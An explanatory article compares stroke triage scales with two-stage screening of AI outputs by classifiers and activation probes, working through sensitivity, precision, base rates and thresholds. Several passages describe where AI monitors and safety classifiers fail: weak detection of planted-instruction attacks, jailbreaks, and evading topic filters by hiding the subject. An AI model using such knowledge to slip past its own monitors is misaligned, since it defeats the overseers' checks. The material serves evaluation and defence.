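# Two-stage screening for unsafe AI outputs, compared with stroke triage

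## How the accuracy of a screening test is measured

Two-stage screening is a way to find rare, serious cases in a large stream without examining every case closely. The first stage is a cheap, fast test of every case. The second is a slower, more expensive check of only the cases that the first stage passes on. In stroke care, paramedics use a short bedside scale to help decide which patients to rush to a hospital that can image the brain. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding agents, similarly use a small classifier to score the model's outputs and send the suspicious ones to a stronger model or a human reader.

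A paramedic may have one minute to assess a patient, and a classifier has a few milliseconds to assess a model output. In that time, the test only has to identify whether the case needs a more thorough examination. Medical statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the same standard calculations to measure how well a quick test does this, though some of the names differ.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

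Measuring a screening test's accuracy means comparing its results with a reference standard, which is the best available verdict on each case. For stroke scales, the reference standard is the final diagnosis. The Cochrane review *Prehospital stroke scales as screening tools for early identification of stroke* (2019) included only studies that compared the scale's result with a final diagnosis. For AI outputs, the reference standard is a correct application of a stated policy on harmful content, which in practice usually means a careful reading by a trained person. An output is unsafe if a trained person reading it carefully would judge it harmful under that policy.

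"Positive" in this vocabulary means that the condition is present, or that the test reports it as present. It is rarely good news. Take 1,000 cases, 100 of them truly positive, and a test that catches 90% of the positive cases and clears 80% of the negative ones:

| | Truly positive | Truly negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 true positives (hits) | 180 false positives (false alarms) | 270 |
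| Test negative | 10 false negatives (misses) | 720 true negatives | 730 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come out of these four cells.

| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (base rate) | Share of screened cases that are truly positive | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of truly positive cases that the test catches | 90/100 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of truly negative cases that the test clears | 720/900 = 80% |
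| False-positive rate | One minus specificity | 180/900 = 20% |
| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of positive results that are true positives | 90/270 = 33% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of negative results that are true negatives | 720/730 = 98.6% |
| Accuracy | Share of all results that are right | 810/1,000 = 81% |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | How many times more common that result is among truly positive cases than among truly negative ones | 90%/20% = 4.5 |

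Sensitivity and specificity describe how a test performs on cases whose true status is known. *Diagnostic tests 1* (Altman and Bland, 1994) points out that someone holding a test result knows only the result and wants to know the true status. Precision and negative predictive value give the share of positive and negative results, respectively, that are correct. In the example, the test catches nine in ten positive cases, but about two of every three cases it picks out are actually negative.

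### Why precision depends on prevalence

If only 1% of cases are truly positive, 1,000 cases include 10 positives, of which the same test catches 9 and misses 1. It also produces 198 false alarms among the 990 negatives. Precision therefore drops to 9 in 207, about 4%, although the test is the same. The negative predictive value rises to 99.9%, but this is less impressive than it sounds because 99% of the cases were negative before testing.

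Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives precision at any prevalence:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Precision falls when the condition is rare because false alarms, the second term in the denominator, come from the negative group, which then includes nearly everyone. Altman and Bland's second note, *Diagnostic tests 2* (1994), uses the real example of a liver scan with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 63%. In the original study, three quarters of the patients had diseased livers, and precision was 88%. In a clinic where only a quarter of patients had diseased livers, precision would be 45%.

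Likelihood ratios make the same calculation quicker because they multiply the odds directly. At a prevalence of 10%, odds of 1 to 9 times a ratio of 4.5 give 1 to 2, or 33%. At a prevalence of 1%, odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 22, or about 4%. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) repeats a common rule of thumb that a ratio above 10 is strong evidence for a diagnosis and one below 0.1 is strong evidence against it. In the paper's example, a history of heavy smoking has a ratio of about 20 for obstructive airway disease and raises a patient's probability of having it from 10% to 69%. The rule suits clinics, where the starting probability is rarely tiny. When the starting probability is one in a thousand, a ratio of 20 raises it only to 2%.

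This matters for AI monitoring, where the published figures often come from test sets with much more bad behaviour than ordinary traffic is likely to contain. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), includes the Bayes calculation. Rogue behaviour made up 8.1% of its test set. One monitor, a language model acting as judge, caught 95.4% of it with a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which gives a precision of 60%. Another caught 86%, but with a false-positive rate of 78%, so 91% of its alerts were false. The first monitor's likelihood ratio is 17, while the second's is 1.1, so a positive result from the second is barely evidence of rogue behaviour. If one case in a thousand were rogue, the first monitor's precision would fall below 2%.

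Plain accuracy can be misleading when few cases are positive. At 1% prevalence, a test that calls every case negative is 99% accurate but catches no positive cases, while the test in the worked example above is 80% accurate and catches nine in ten. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, which tested whether seven models could forecast risky actions by an agent. Some models missed many of the risky actions but still had fairly high accuracy, because most of the recorded actions were safe.

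The F1 score, a kind of average of precision and sensitivity that machine-learning papers often report, can also mislead, because a monitor that flags everything can score well when unsafe cases are common. The benchmark *PreAct-Bench* (2026) pairs each ethical sequence of agent actions with an unethical one, so a monitor that called every sequence unethical would score 0.667. A very small language model got that same score in all five subject areas. Three purpose-built safety classifiers scored lower, between 0.175 and 0.261. If only 1% of the sequences were unethical, calling them all unethical would score 0.02.

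The worked example held sensitivity and specificity fixed while prevalence changed, but in real tests they tend to change too. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, report that a test developed among high-risk people tends to have lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a lower-risk population. The mix of cases matters as well as their number. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) ran Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier from Meta, on two sets of violations. It caught 85% of a hand-picked set but only 54% of a set of attacks that plant instructions in the material an agent reads. The false-positive rates were nearly the same, at 9% and 10%. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without a description of the cases used to measure it.

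### Thresholds and the ROC curve

Most tests produce a number rather than a yes or no, and someone chooses a threshold, the score at or above which the test counts as positive. With a lower threshold, the test catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every possible threshold, showing the available trade-offs between them. Engineers developed it in the 1950s to evaluate radar detection (Altman and Bland, *Diagnostic tests 3*, 1994). The curve for a perfect test runs up the left side of the plot and along the top, while the curve for a useless test follows the diagonal. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, which is one half for random guessing.

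Changing the threshold moves the test to a different point on the same curve, which reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires a better test, with a curve that lies above the old one.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) show how steep the trade-off can be in *Reasoning's Razor*. They trained a language model to classify text as safe or unsafe and ran it in two modes, one that wrote out its reasoning before the verdict and one that gave the verdict directly. The sensitivities below are the paper's averages over nine benchmark sets. The last column is calculated from those averages using Bayes' rule, assuming a prevalence of 1%.

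| Mode | False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Precision at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With reasoning, default threshold | 15.3% | 76.9% | 4.8% |
| With reasoning | 5% | 46.0% | 8.5% |
| With reasoning | 3% | 32.2% | 9.8% |
| With reasoning | 1% | 13.8% | 12.2% |
| Without reasoning | 1% | 40.0% | 28.8% |

When the threshold is tightened from the default to a 1% false-positive rate, the reasoning mode loses four fifths of its catches. Reasoning gave the higher overall accuracy, but at a 1% false-positive rate the mode without it caught almost three times as much (last row). Chegini and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence: as the model reasons, its score moves towards certainty even when it is wrong, so its worst mistakes score about as high as its most confident correct detections, and no threshold can separate them. When two curves cross like this, which test is better depends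 on how many false alarms are acceptable.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three off-the-shelf classifiers on harmful and benign medical questions. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked over 98% of the harmful questions, but Llama Guard wrongly blocked 6.4% of the benign ones and ShieldGemma only 1.3%, so ShieldGemma is the better test on those questions. OpenAI's moderation service had a sensitivity of 46% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 460. That ratio should be treated with caution, because 0.1% here is a single benign question out of about 1,000, and one more false alarm would have halved the ratio.

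The best point on the curve depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common the condition is, and it is not necessarily the point that maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. For cancer screening in the general population, Altman and Bland would accept many false positives to catch most cases, because a second test can then rule out the false positives.

### Replacement, triage and add-on tests

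In *Comparative accuracy*, Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues (2006) argue that where a new test enters an existing routine determines how to evaluate it. They distinguish three roles for such a test.

A replacement test takes the place of an older one, as magnetic resonance imaging has mostly done with myelography for finding spinal cord injuries. Evaluating a replacement means comparing its accuracy with that of the older test, preferably in the same patients.

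An add-on test is used after the existing tests, often only for a subgroup of patients. Positron emission tomography is expensive, so doctors may reserve it for cancer patients in whom ordinary scans found no distant spread. An add-on can find additional cases or rule out false positives. Family doctors who screen for depression with two questions get fewer false positives, with no loss of sensitivity, if they also ask whether the patient wants help.

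A triage test is done before the existing test, and only people with a particular triage result go on to the existing test. For example, the Ottawa ankle rules are a short decision aid for injured ankles. If the result is negative, a fracture is unlikely and the patient can skip the x-ray. The rules don't have to be as accurate as an x-ray, as long as they reduce the number of people who need one without missing fractures.

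The first stage of a two-stage screen is a triage test. A positive result escalates a case, which means sending it to the second stage without yet acting on it. A flag is the whole system's final positive verdict, which leads to blocking or some other action. A false alarm therefore has different consequences at each stage. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about detectors of AI-generated images, whose scores may be good enough to queue a picture for inspection but far too weak to support a public accusation. In the worked example with 100 positive cases, a precision of 33% would be unacceptable in a system that blocked on the first result. When the first stage is used for triage, the expensive second stage examines 270 cases instead of 1,000, but 10 positive cases are missed.

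Judging the first stage by its own accuracy can therefore lead to choosing the wrong test. Suppose a rival test has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 95%. On the same 1,000 cases, its accuracy is 92.5%, compared with 81% for the first test, and its precision is 61%, compared with 33%. But it misses 30 positive cases instead of 10, and the second stage cannot catch them because it never receives them. Triage follows a rule that *Addressing the need for economic modelling* calls the "AND" rule, under which the final result is positive only if every test is positive, so the sensitivity of the two stages together can never exceed that of the first.

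Specificity also matters when the second stage has limited capacity. Bouttell and Hawkins (2021), in *Evaluation of Triage Tests When Existing Test Capacity Is Constrained*, modelled the use of rapid COVID-19 tests before laboratory tests, and found that when laboratory capacity was short, a triage test with high specificity led to more cases being found. Limited capacity can also reverse the ranking of the two tests in the example. If the second stage has room for only 115 cases, drawn at random from those escalated, it receives about 38 truly positive cases from the sensitive test and all 70 from the rival.

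With AI agents, the pathway has one more step, because the agent reacts to being stopped. Zhao and colleagues put a gate in front of an agent that blocked any action a second model predicted would be risky. On office-style digital tasks, the gate raised one agent's safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100, while task completion fell only slightly, from 83.6 to 82.4. When they deliberately inverted the predictions, the safety score rose further, to 90.1, but task completion fell to 13.7, so anyone comparing only safety scores would have chosen the gate with the wrong predictions.

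Bossuyt and colleagues assume that a full test already exists and that everyone would otherwise get it, so they compare triage with testing everybody. This comparison suits ankle injuries well but AI outputs less well, because no company could have people read every output its models produce. *Targeted test evaluation* adds a fourth role, the "new test", which introduces testing where there was none, as a population screening programme does. An output screen is arguably closer to this role, in which case the comparison is with no screening at all, and the measures are how many unsafe outputs the two stages stop together and how much reviewing and wrongful blocking that involves.

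## Stroke care: a quick bedside scale before brain imaging

A stroke happens when a blood vessel supplying the brain suddenly becomes blocked or bursts. In an ischaemic stroke, the more common kind, a clot cuts off the blood supply. In a haemorrhagic stroke, blood leaks into or around the brain. A transient ischaemic attack (TIA) is a blockage that clears by itself, and studies of stroke scales usually count it as a stroke.

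Doctors can reopen a blocked vessel in two ways. Thrombolysis dissolves the clot with a drug, and thrombectomy removes it through a thin tube that a specialist threads up the artery. Both work better the sooner they start. But thrombolysis can be disastrous in someone whose brain is bleeding, and a paramedic can't reliably tell a clot from a bleed at the bedside, so a scan has to come first.

### From the emergency call to treatment

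Screening begins with the emergency call. *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), the current American guideline, states that it is reasonable for dispatchers to ask callers a short set of stroke questions. These questions are a weak test. Across the studies reviewed in the guideline, dispatchers who used a stroke-specific scale recognised between 48% and 80% of strokes, and between 24% and 88% of the calls they flagged as strokes were strokes.

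The ambulance crew then examines the patient with a brief scale. They also measure blood sugar, because very low sugar can cause symptoms like those of a stroke, and ask when the patient was last well, because the time limits for treatment run from then. The crew should leave the scene within 15 minutes and call ahead to the hospital. This call, known as pre-notification, gives the stroke team time to assemble. In a registry of 371,988 American patients, those whose hospital had advance notice waited 26 minutes for a scan, compared with 31 for the others, and 78 minutes for thrombolysis, compared with 80. These gains are small, but a phone call takes little effort, and about a third of eligible patients still arrive without one.

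Hospitals aim to scan the brain within about 25 minutes of arrival. If the scan shows no bleeding and the symptoms are disabling, doctors can normally give thrombolysis up to 4.5 hours after onset. If a scan of the blood vessels shows a clot in a large artery, some patients can have a thrombectomy as late as 24 hours after they were last well.

Most of the delay comes before the ambulance arrives. Among the Dutch patients in *Prehospital stroke detection scales* (Dekker, Moudrous and colleagues, 2024), the median time from first symptoms was 82 minutes to the ambulance's arrival and 111 minutes to reaching hospital. Patients who had thrombolysis waited a median of 21 minutes for it after reaching hospital. A scale that takes about a minute adds almost nothing to the total, but sending a patient to a hospital without a stroke team could add a lot.

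### Face, arm and speech

Two of the most widely used scales are the Cincinnati Prehospital Stroke Scale (CPSS) and the Face-Arm-Speech-Time test (FAST). Both check whether the face droops, whether an arm is weak, and whether speech is abnormal. ("Time" is a reminder to hurry.) The only difference is that the CPSS gives the patient a set sentence to repeat. On either scale, a single abnormal item makes the result positive.

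Dekker and colleagues made the largest direct comparison of these scales so far. They studied 3,317 adults for whom paramedics in four Dutch regions had activated a stroke code, which alerts the hospital to have a stroke team and a scanner ready. They used the signs that paramedics had recorded before reaching hospital to calculate each patient's score on seven scales, then compared the results with the treating doctor's final diagnosis. That diagnosis was stroke or TIA for 2,240 patients (67.5%). The other 1,077 had stroke mimics, which are other conditions that look like a stroke. The most common were functional neurological disorders (problems in how the nervous system works, without the damage a stroke causes), epileptic seizures and inner-ear disorders.

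The last column below gives the share of the 715 stroke patients treated with thrombolysis or thrombectomy whom each scale would have missed.

| Scale | What it checks | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Treated patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPACS (Medic Prehospital Assessment for Code Stroke) | Face, arm, speech, leg, gaze | 84% | 30% | 71% | 10.3% |
| sNIHSS-EMS (a shortened hospital scale) | Face, arm, speech, leg, sensation, consciousness | 84% | 28% | 71% | 10.5% |
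| OPSS (Ontario Prehospital Stroke Screen) | Face, arm, speech, leg | 83% | 31% | 71% | 11.2% |
| MASS (Melbourne Ambulance Stroke Screen) | Face, arm, speech, grip | 82% | 30% | 71% | 13.3% |
| CPSS/FAST | Face, arm, speech | 80% | 34% | 72% | 14.8% |
| LAPSS (Los Angeles Prehospital Stroke Screen) | Face, arm, grip | 66% | 49% | 73% | 25.5% |

CPSS/FAST had a precision of 72%, but 67.5% of all these patients had a stroke. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is only 1.2, so a positive result barely raises the probability of a stroke. A negative result isn't much more informative, since more than half of the patients with one had also had a stroke. The best three scales were right about 66% of the time, slightly less often than a rule that diagnosed every patient with a stroke.

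Dekker and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off. If paramedics had activated a stroke code only when the most accurate scale, MedPACS, was positive, they would have avoided almost a third of the needless activations, or about 320 patients with mimics in this cohort. They would also have missed 16% of strokes, or about 360. Of these, 74 were in patients who went on to have thrombolysis or thrombectomy, 10% of all those treated. Some of the other missed cases were TIAs, which don't need emergency treatment to reopen a vessel, so the trade-off is less bad than the totals suggest. The authors don't say which choice is right, because that depends on how stretched the local ambulances and hospitals are.

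### Why the published figures differ

The CPSS looks much better in the American guideline, where Prabhakaran and colleagues quote a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 69%. For the LAPSS they give 83% and 93%, which would make it an excellent test, but in the Dutch cohort it was the worst of the group.

Both sets of figures come from the Cochrane review *Prehospital stroke scales as screening tools for early identification of stroke*. The reviewers found 11 studies of the CPSS but did not combine them, because the studies were too few in each setting, too different from one another or too open to bias. The guideline's CPSS figures come from one better-quality study. The LAPSS figures combine five studies, four at high risk of bias and one at unclear risk. The reviewers preferred the CPSS for ambulance use because it was consistently the most sensitive scale in the field, but they asked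 readers to treat all their findings as provisional.

Almunif, Alkaabba and colleagues (2026), in *Early Recognition and Referral of Acute Stroke in Primary and Emergency Care*, found sensitivities of 79% to 95% and specificities of 52% to 84% for the common scales. Like earlier reviewers, they judged the studies too different to pool.

Patient selection probably explains much of the gap. The Dutch cohort included only patients whom paramedics suspected of having a stroke. It left out patients whom they judged not to be having one, such as someone with a headache but normal face, arms and speech. Most such patients would have counted as true negatives, so leaving them out lowers the specificity. The same selection also hides any strokes that the paramedics failed to suspect, a form of verification bias. According to Dekker and colleagues, many older studies had different distortions, because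 hospital doctors rather than paramedics examined the patients, or researchers reconstructed the scores afterwards or left out patients with TIAs or mimics. When Dekker and colleagues excluded TIAs from their own analysis, every scale's sensitivity rose by four to six percentage points.

The original LAPSS excludes some patients, including those under 45, those with a history of seizures and those with very abnormal blood sugar. Dekker and colleagues dropped such exclusions so that every scale was tested on the same patients. This made the comparison fair, but it also removed the part of the LAPSS that screens out likely mimics, which may account for some of its fall in specificity.

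The results also depended heavily on how the researchers handled missing data. About 17% of the paramedics' observations were missing, and the researchers filled them in statistically. When they used only the 1,133 patients with complete records, sensitivities fell by 8 to 12 points and specificities rose by 13 to 16. The ranking of the scales hardly changed, so the comparison between them is more trustworthy than any single figure in the table.

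A large stroke usually produces obvious signs, but a small one may cause only some numbness or slightly slurred speech. *Presenting symptoms and diagnostic accuracy of prehospital stroke scales* (Bugge, Guterud and colleagues, 2026) looked at 431 patients from a trial in Oslo who had few or no signs when they reached hospital. All scored 0 to 2 on the National Institutes of Health Stroke Scale (NIHSS), a fuller examination that runs from 0 to 42. Only 152 of them (35%) had had a stroke or TIA. In this group, CPSS/FAST had a sensitivity of 75%, a specificity of 47% and a precision of 43%.

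| Patients | Scale | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single study quoted in the American guideline | CPSS | 89% | 69% | 2.9 |
| Dutch stroke codes | CPSS/FAST | 80% | 34% | 1.2 |
| Oslo, mild symptoms | CPSS/FAST | 75% | 47% | 1.4 |
| Five studies combined in the Cochrane review | LAPSS | 83% | 93% | 12 |
| Dutch stroke codes | LAPSS | 66% | 49% | 1.3 |
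| Oslo, mild symptoms | LAPSS | 42% | 80% | 2.1 |

Precision was lower in Oslo (43%) than in the Dutch cohort (72%) because stroke was less common among the Oslo patients. The scale misses a few more of the mild strokes, but its likelihood ratio is slightly higher in Oslo. If 67.5% of the Oslo patients had had strokes, its precision would have been about 75%.

A longer examination did not solve the problem either. The full NIHSS caught 95% of the mild strokes, but it also flagged 84% of the mimics, because those patients had at least one symptom that it covers. About 23% of each group had difficulty finding or understanding words. Dizziness was more common among the mimics (43%) than among the strokes (26%), but a paramedic who dismissed every dizzy patient would miss about a quarter of the mild strokes.

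These figures also have weaknesses. Bugge and colleagues calculated the scores from ambulance notes, which were often as vague as "unwell". A stroke doctor had already accepted every patient after a telephone discussion, and the researchers suspect that some paramedics embellished symptoms to get a patient accepted.

### What happens after a negative result

Unlike a strict two-stage screen, stroke care doesn't stop at a negative first result. Dutch paramedics could activate a stroke code after a positive FAST or because of any other neurological symptom that worried them, and they were told to do so on the slightest suspicion. Dekker and colleagues report that about 20% of the patients in their cohort were FAST-negative. On the reconstructed scale, the figure is closer to a quarter. On arrival at hospital, 28% of the cohort had no deficit on the NIHSS.

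In effect, the Dutch first stage escalates a patient if either the scale or the paramedic's judgement is positive. Combining two tests this way raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, and the gain in sensitivity was important here. If a positive scale had been required, CPSS/FAST would have kept 106 of the 715 treated patients from going through as stroke codes. Some of them might still have reached treatment by a slower route, but the delay would have been harmful because the treatment is so time-sensitive.

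In the Norwegian system, the paramedic telephones a stroke doctor after using the scale and describes the patient. They decide together where the ambulance should go, but the doctor has the final say. Bugge and colleagues argue that in a well-resourced system paramedics should aim to catch as many strokes as possible and use this conversation to rule out the mimics, ideally before the patient reaches hospital.

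This helps explain why Prabhakaran and colleagues, in the American guideline, give their strongest class of recommendation to using a brief scale in the ambulance, even though they call the scales "nondiagnostic". With a scale, paramedics check the same signs every time and share a common language with the hospital, even though the scale is not accurate enough to settle whether a patient has had a stroke. The common adult scales perform poorly in children, and Prabhakaran and colleagues consider their usefulness there uncertain.

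### What the scans can detect

The second stage of stroke care is brain imaging, usually starting with plain computed tomography (CT). CT is quick, widely available and very good at showing fresh bleeding, but it can't always show whether a patient has had a stroke, because brain tissue may look normal in the first hours after a clot.

The Lancet study *Magnetic resonance imaging and computed tomography in emergency assessment of patients* (2007) compared CT with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) in people with suspected stroke. According to HealthDay's *MRI more accurate than CT for diagnosing stroke*, 217 of the 356 patients had a final diagnosis of acute stroke. CT detected about 25% of those strokes, a sensitivity well below that of the bedside scales. The two methods found bleeding about equally often, but MRI was much better at finding ischaemic damage, and the researchers concluded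 that it should be the preferred test.

Stroke is hard to detect in patients with dizziness, whether with a bedside scale or with CT. *Prevalence of Stroke and Diagnostic Performance of Emergency MRI* covered 129 patients whose only symptom was sudden dizziness. MRI had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 100%, compared with 52% and 80% for plain CT. The review *Emergency MRI in acute dizziness and headache* reports that CT has a sensitivity of only about 30% for ischaemic stroke in such patients, partly because it shows the back of the skull poorly.

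CT remains the usual first scan because doctors mainly need it to check whether thrombolysis would be dangerous. Prabhakaran and colleagues note that plain CT is enough for most decisions about thrombolysis. If the symptoms fit a stroke and the scan shows no bleeding, the doctor can treat even if the scan looks normal. A negative CT therefore removes one reason not to treat, but it doesn't cancel the positive result from the first stage, as a negative second test would under the "AND" rule for two tests in series. The diagnosis still rests largely on the examination.

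A second scan, CT angiography, uses dye to show whether a clot is blocking a large artery. Doctors need this scan to choose patients for thrombectomy, for which at most 10% to 15% of stroke patients are eligible. MRI can show both bleeding and damaged tissue, but many hospitals can't provide it as quickly as CT. Some regions run mobile stroke units, ambulances with a CT scanner, which bring the second stage to the patient. Trials have found that these units speed up thrombolysis and leave eligible patients less disabled, and the guideline recommends them where they exist.

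The reference standard is the final diagnosis, because no single scan is decisive. Even with MRI, the best scan, 2 of the 33 patients with a stroke in the dizziness study had a normal first result, and the damage only appeared on a later MRI. The final diagnosis draws on the examination, all the scans and what happened to the patient afterwards. In the Dutch cohort, the treating doctor made it at discharge or after three months.

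The final diagnosis is still a judgement, and it isn't fully independent of the test under study. Bugge and colleagues note that the Oslo doctors chose who had an MRI and may have been more likely to diagnose a TIA or small stroke in someone with the classic symptoms. That would make the short scales seem more accurate than they are, because they are based on those symptoms. The way doctors reach the diagnosis can also change the apparent error rate. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Telestroke systems and thrombolysis decisions*, reviewed studies of hospitals that consult a stroke specialist by video. In some of these, about a quarter of the patients who had thrombolysis were later classed as mimics. A Canadian study that re-examined the records and scans in detail found that about 5% were mimics.

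### The harm of a false alarm

Most false alarms in stroke care waste money and time. An ambulance goes to a more distant hospital, a stroke team assembles, and someone has a scan they didn't need. Up to half of stroke codes turn out to be other conditions that mimic stroke, which puts considerable strain on emergency departments. The harm is still fairly mild, because the second stage usually stops the error from going further.

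Sometimes it doesn't. In the Dutch cohort, 48 of the 1,077 patients with mimics (4.5%) received thrombolysis, a drug that could only hurt them. They made up 7% of everyone who had it. The main danger is symptomatic intracranial haemorrhage, meaning bleeding inside the skull that makes the patient worse, and several studies have measured how often it happens. Zhang and colleagues collected the results:

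| Study | Mimic patients given thrombolysis | Symptomatic bleeding inside the skull |
|---|---|---|
| American registry | 2,517 | 0.4% (3.5% in treated ischaemic strokes) |
| NOR-TEST, a randomised trial of two clot-dissolving drugs | 181 | None |
| Prospective cohort | 75 | 1.3% (one patient) |
| Pooled analysis published with that cohort | Not stated | 0.5% |

The American guideline also gives a figure of 0.5%, which would mean about one serious bleed in every four groups of 48 treated mimics. *External validation of stroke mimic prediction scales in the emergency department* reports one patient with a mimic who bled after thrombolysis and needed urgent surgery to remove the blood. The figures apply only to people whose scan had already ruled out a haemorrhage, so they don't show how safe the drug would be if paramedics gave it based on the scale alone.

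An untreated stroke can leave permanent disability. For thrombectomy, Prabhakaran and colleagues cite a number needed to treat as low as three, meaning that one patient benefits for every three treated. They accept that faster thrombolysis may mean treating more mimics, and advise against delaying it for extra tests unless the doctor has a particular reason to suspect a mimic or a raised risk of bleeding. Stroke services can accept a first stage with a specificity of 34% because a false alarm at that stage does little harm compared with a miss, which may be irreversible.

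### One scale, two thresholds

The balance changes when paramedics have to choose a hospital. Only some hospitals can perform a thrombectomy, and a patient with a large-vessel occlusion (a clot in one of the brain's main arteries) might do better going straight to a hospital that can. But this can mean driving past a nearer hospital that could give thrombolysis sooner.

At its usual threshold of one abnormal item, CPSS/FAST missed only 3 of the 202 Dutch patients who had a thrombectomy. But it is a poor way to choose patients for the procedure, because it was positive in roughly 2,500 of the 3,317 patients, and only about 8% of those had a thrombectomy. Sending everyone with a positive result to a thrombectomy centre would mean sending three quarters of all stroke codes there.

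One remedy is to keep the scale but raise the threshold, for example by requiring two abnormal items on the CPSS instead of one. The shortened hospital scale in the Dutch comparison has official thresholds of one point for a suspected stroke and six points for a suspected large-vessel occlusion.

Stricter criteria lower sensitivity considerably. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe a Dutch study of seven scales for finding occlusions in the main arteries at the front of the brain. Sensitivity ranged from 38% to 62%, and specificity from 78% to 88%. In another Dutch study, 12% of patients had such an occlusion. At that prevalence, a scale with 50% sensitivity and 83% specificity, the midpoints of those ranges, would miss half of the occlusions, and only about 29% of its positive results would be correct.

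Paramedics in Chicago first use the CPSS to detect a stroke, then a three-item severity scale and a finger-to-nose test to identify a likely large-vessel occlusion. After the city began sending these patients to the nearest comprehensive stroke centre in 2018, the share of ambulance patients with ischaemic stroke who had a thrombectomy rose from 4.8% to 13.6%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed, and more thrombectomies don't necessarily mean better recoveries.

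RACECAT, a randomised trial in Catalonia, assigned 1,401 patients with a suspected large-vessel occlusion to go either straight to a distant thrombectomy centre or to the local stroke hospital first. Those who went straight to the distant centre were more likely to have a thrombectomy (49% against 39%) but less likely to have thrombolysis (48% against 60%), and after 90 days the two groups had similar levels of disability. The local hospitals in the trial were unusually fast at treating and transferring patients, so the result may not hold elsewhere. Patients who turned out to have a brain haemorrhage, which thrombectomy cannot treat, had worse outcomes if they were taken on the longer journey to the distant centre.

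## Cheap automated screens that decide which AI outputs get a closer look

AI developers train a classifier on examples of safe and unsafe text because they have no equivalent of the stroke scale's short list of signs. They run it on every exchange (a user's messages and the model's reply), often repeatedly while the model is still writing, so each run has to use very little compute.

The best-documented systems cover a few severe harms, mainly help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers also train the models to refuse requests for such help. The screens are a second defence, largely against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round that training.

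### What the first stage reads

The crudest first stage is a topic filter, a fast classifier that sorts text by subject. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes one that picks out conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A positive result means only that the subject came up, so the filter may treat a student's question about cell division the same as a request for help with a pathogen. It would not help distinguish one biologist from another, but it still removes most of the second stage's work because most conversations with a chatbot aren't about biology. A user has to hide the subject of the conversation to get past the filter, which is arguably harder than hiding the intent.

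A small fine-tuned classifier is a language model, usually much smaller than the one it screens, that developers have trained further to score text directly for harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generates the training examples from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what the model may do. For example, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. The classifier processes the same text that a person would read, and has to process all of it from scratch.

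A probe instead reads the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The model has already computed these, so the probe adds only a small calculation of its own. However, only someone with access to the model's internals can use a probe. Activation patterns also differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model.

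### How a probe computes its score

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network produces a list of thousands of activations. The probe in Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

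Here, a is the list of activations at the current token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sum inside the brackets is called the logit. The sigmoid function σ turns a logit of 0 into a probability of 50%, a large positive logit into nearly 100% and a large negative one into nearly 0%.

A single odd token can produce a very high score, and in a live system one high score is enough to interrupt the reply. Cunningham and colleagues therefore train the probe on the average logit over the last 16 tokens. Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −2. The odd token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is about −1.4, which gives 20%. In live use they replace this average with a running one that mixes each new logit with the previous average, so that the system has to store only one number.

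Training is also complicated because the labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to give a score before the reply is finished. Two exchanges can open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout that opening, because half of the exchanges that begin that way are labeled "harmful". To avoid this, the team weights the error at each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the smoothed logit. The harmless opening then adds almost nothing to the total error, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily.

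A probe needs far less computation than a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues count 2 × 46 layers × 4,096 activations, or about 377 thousand operations per token, for a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. Running even a small separate classifier, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

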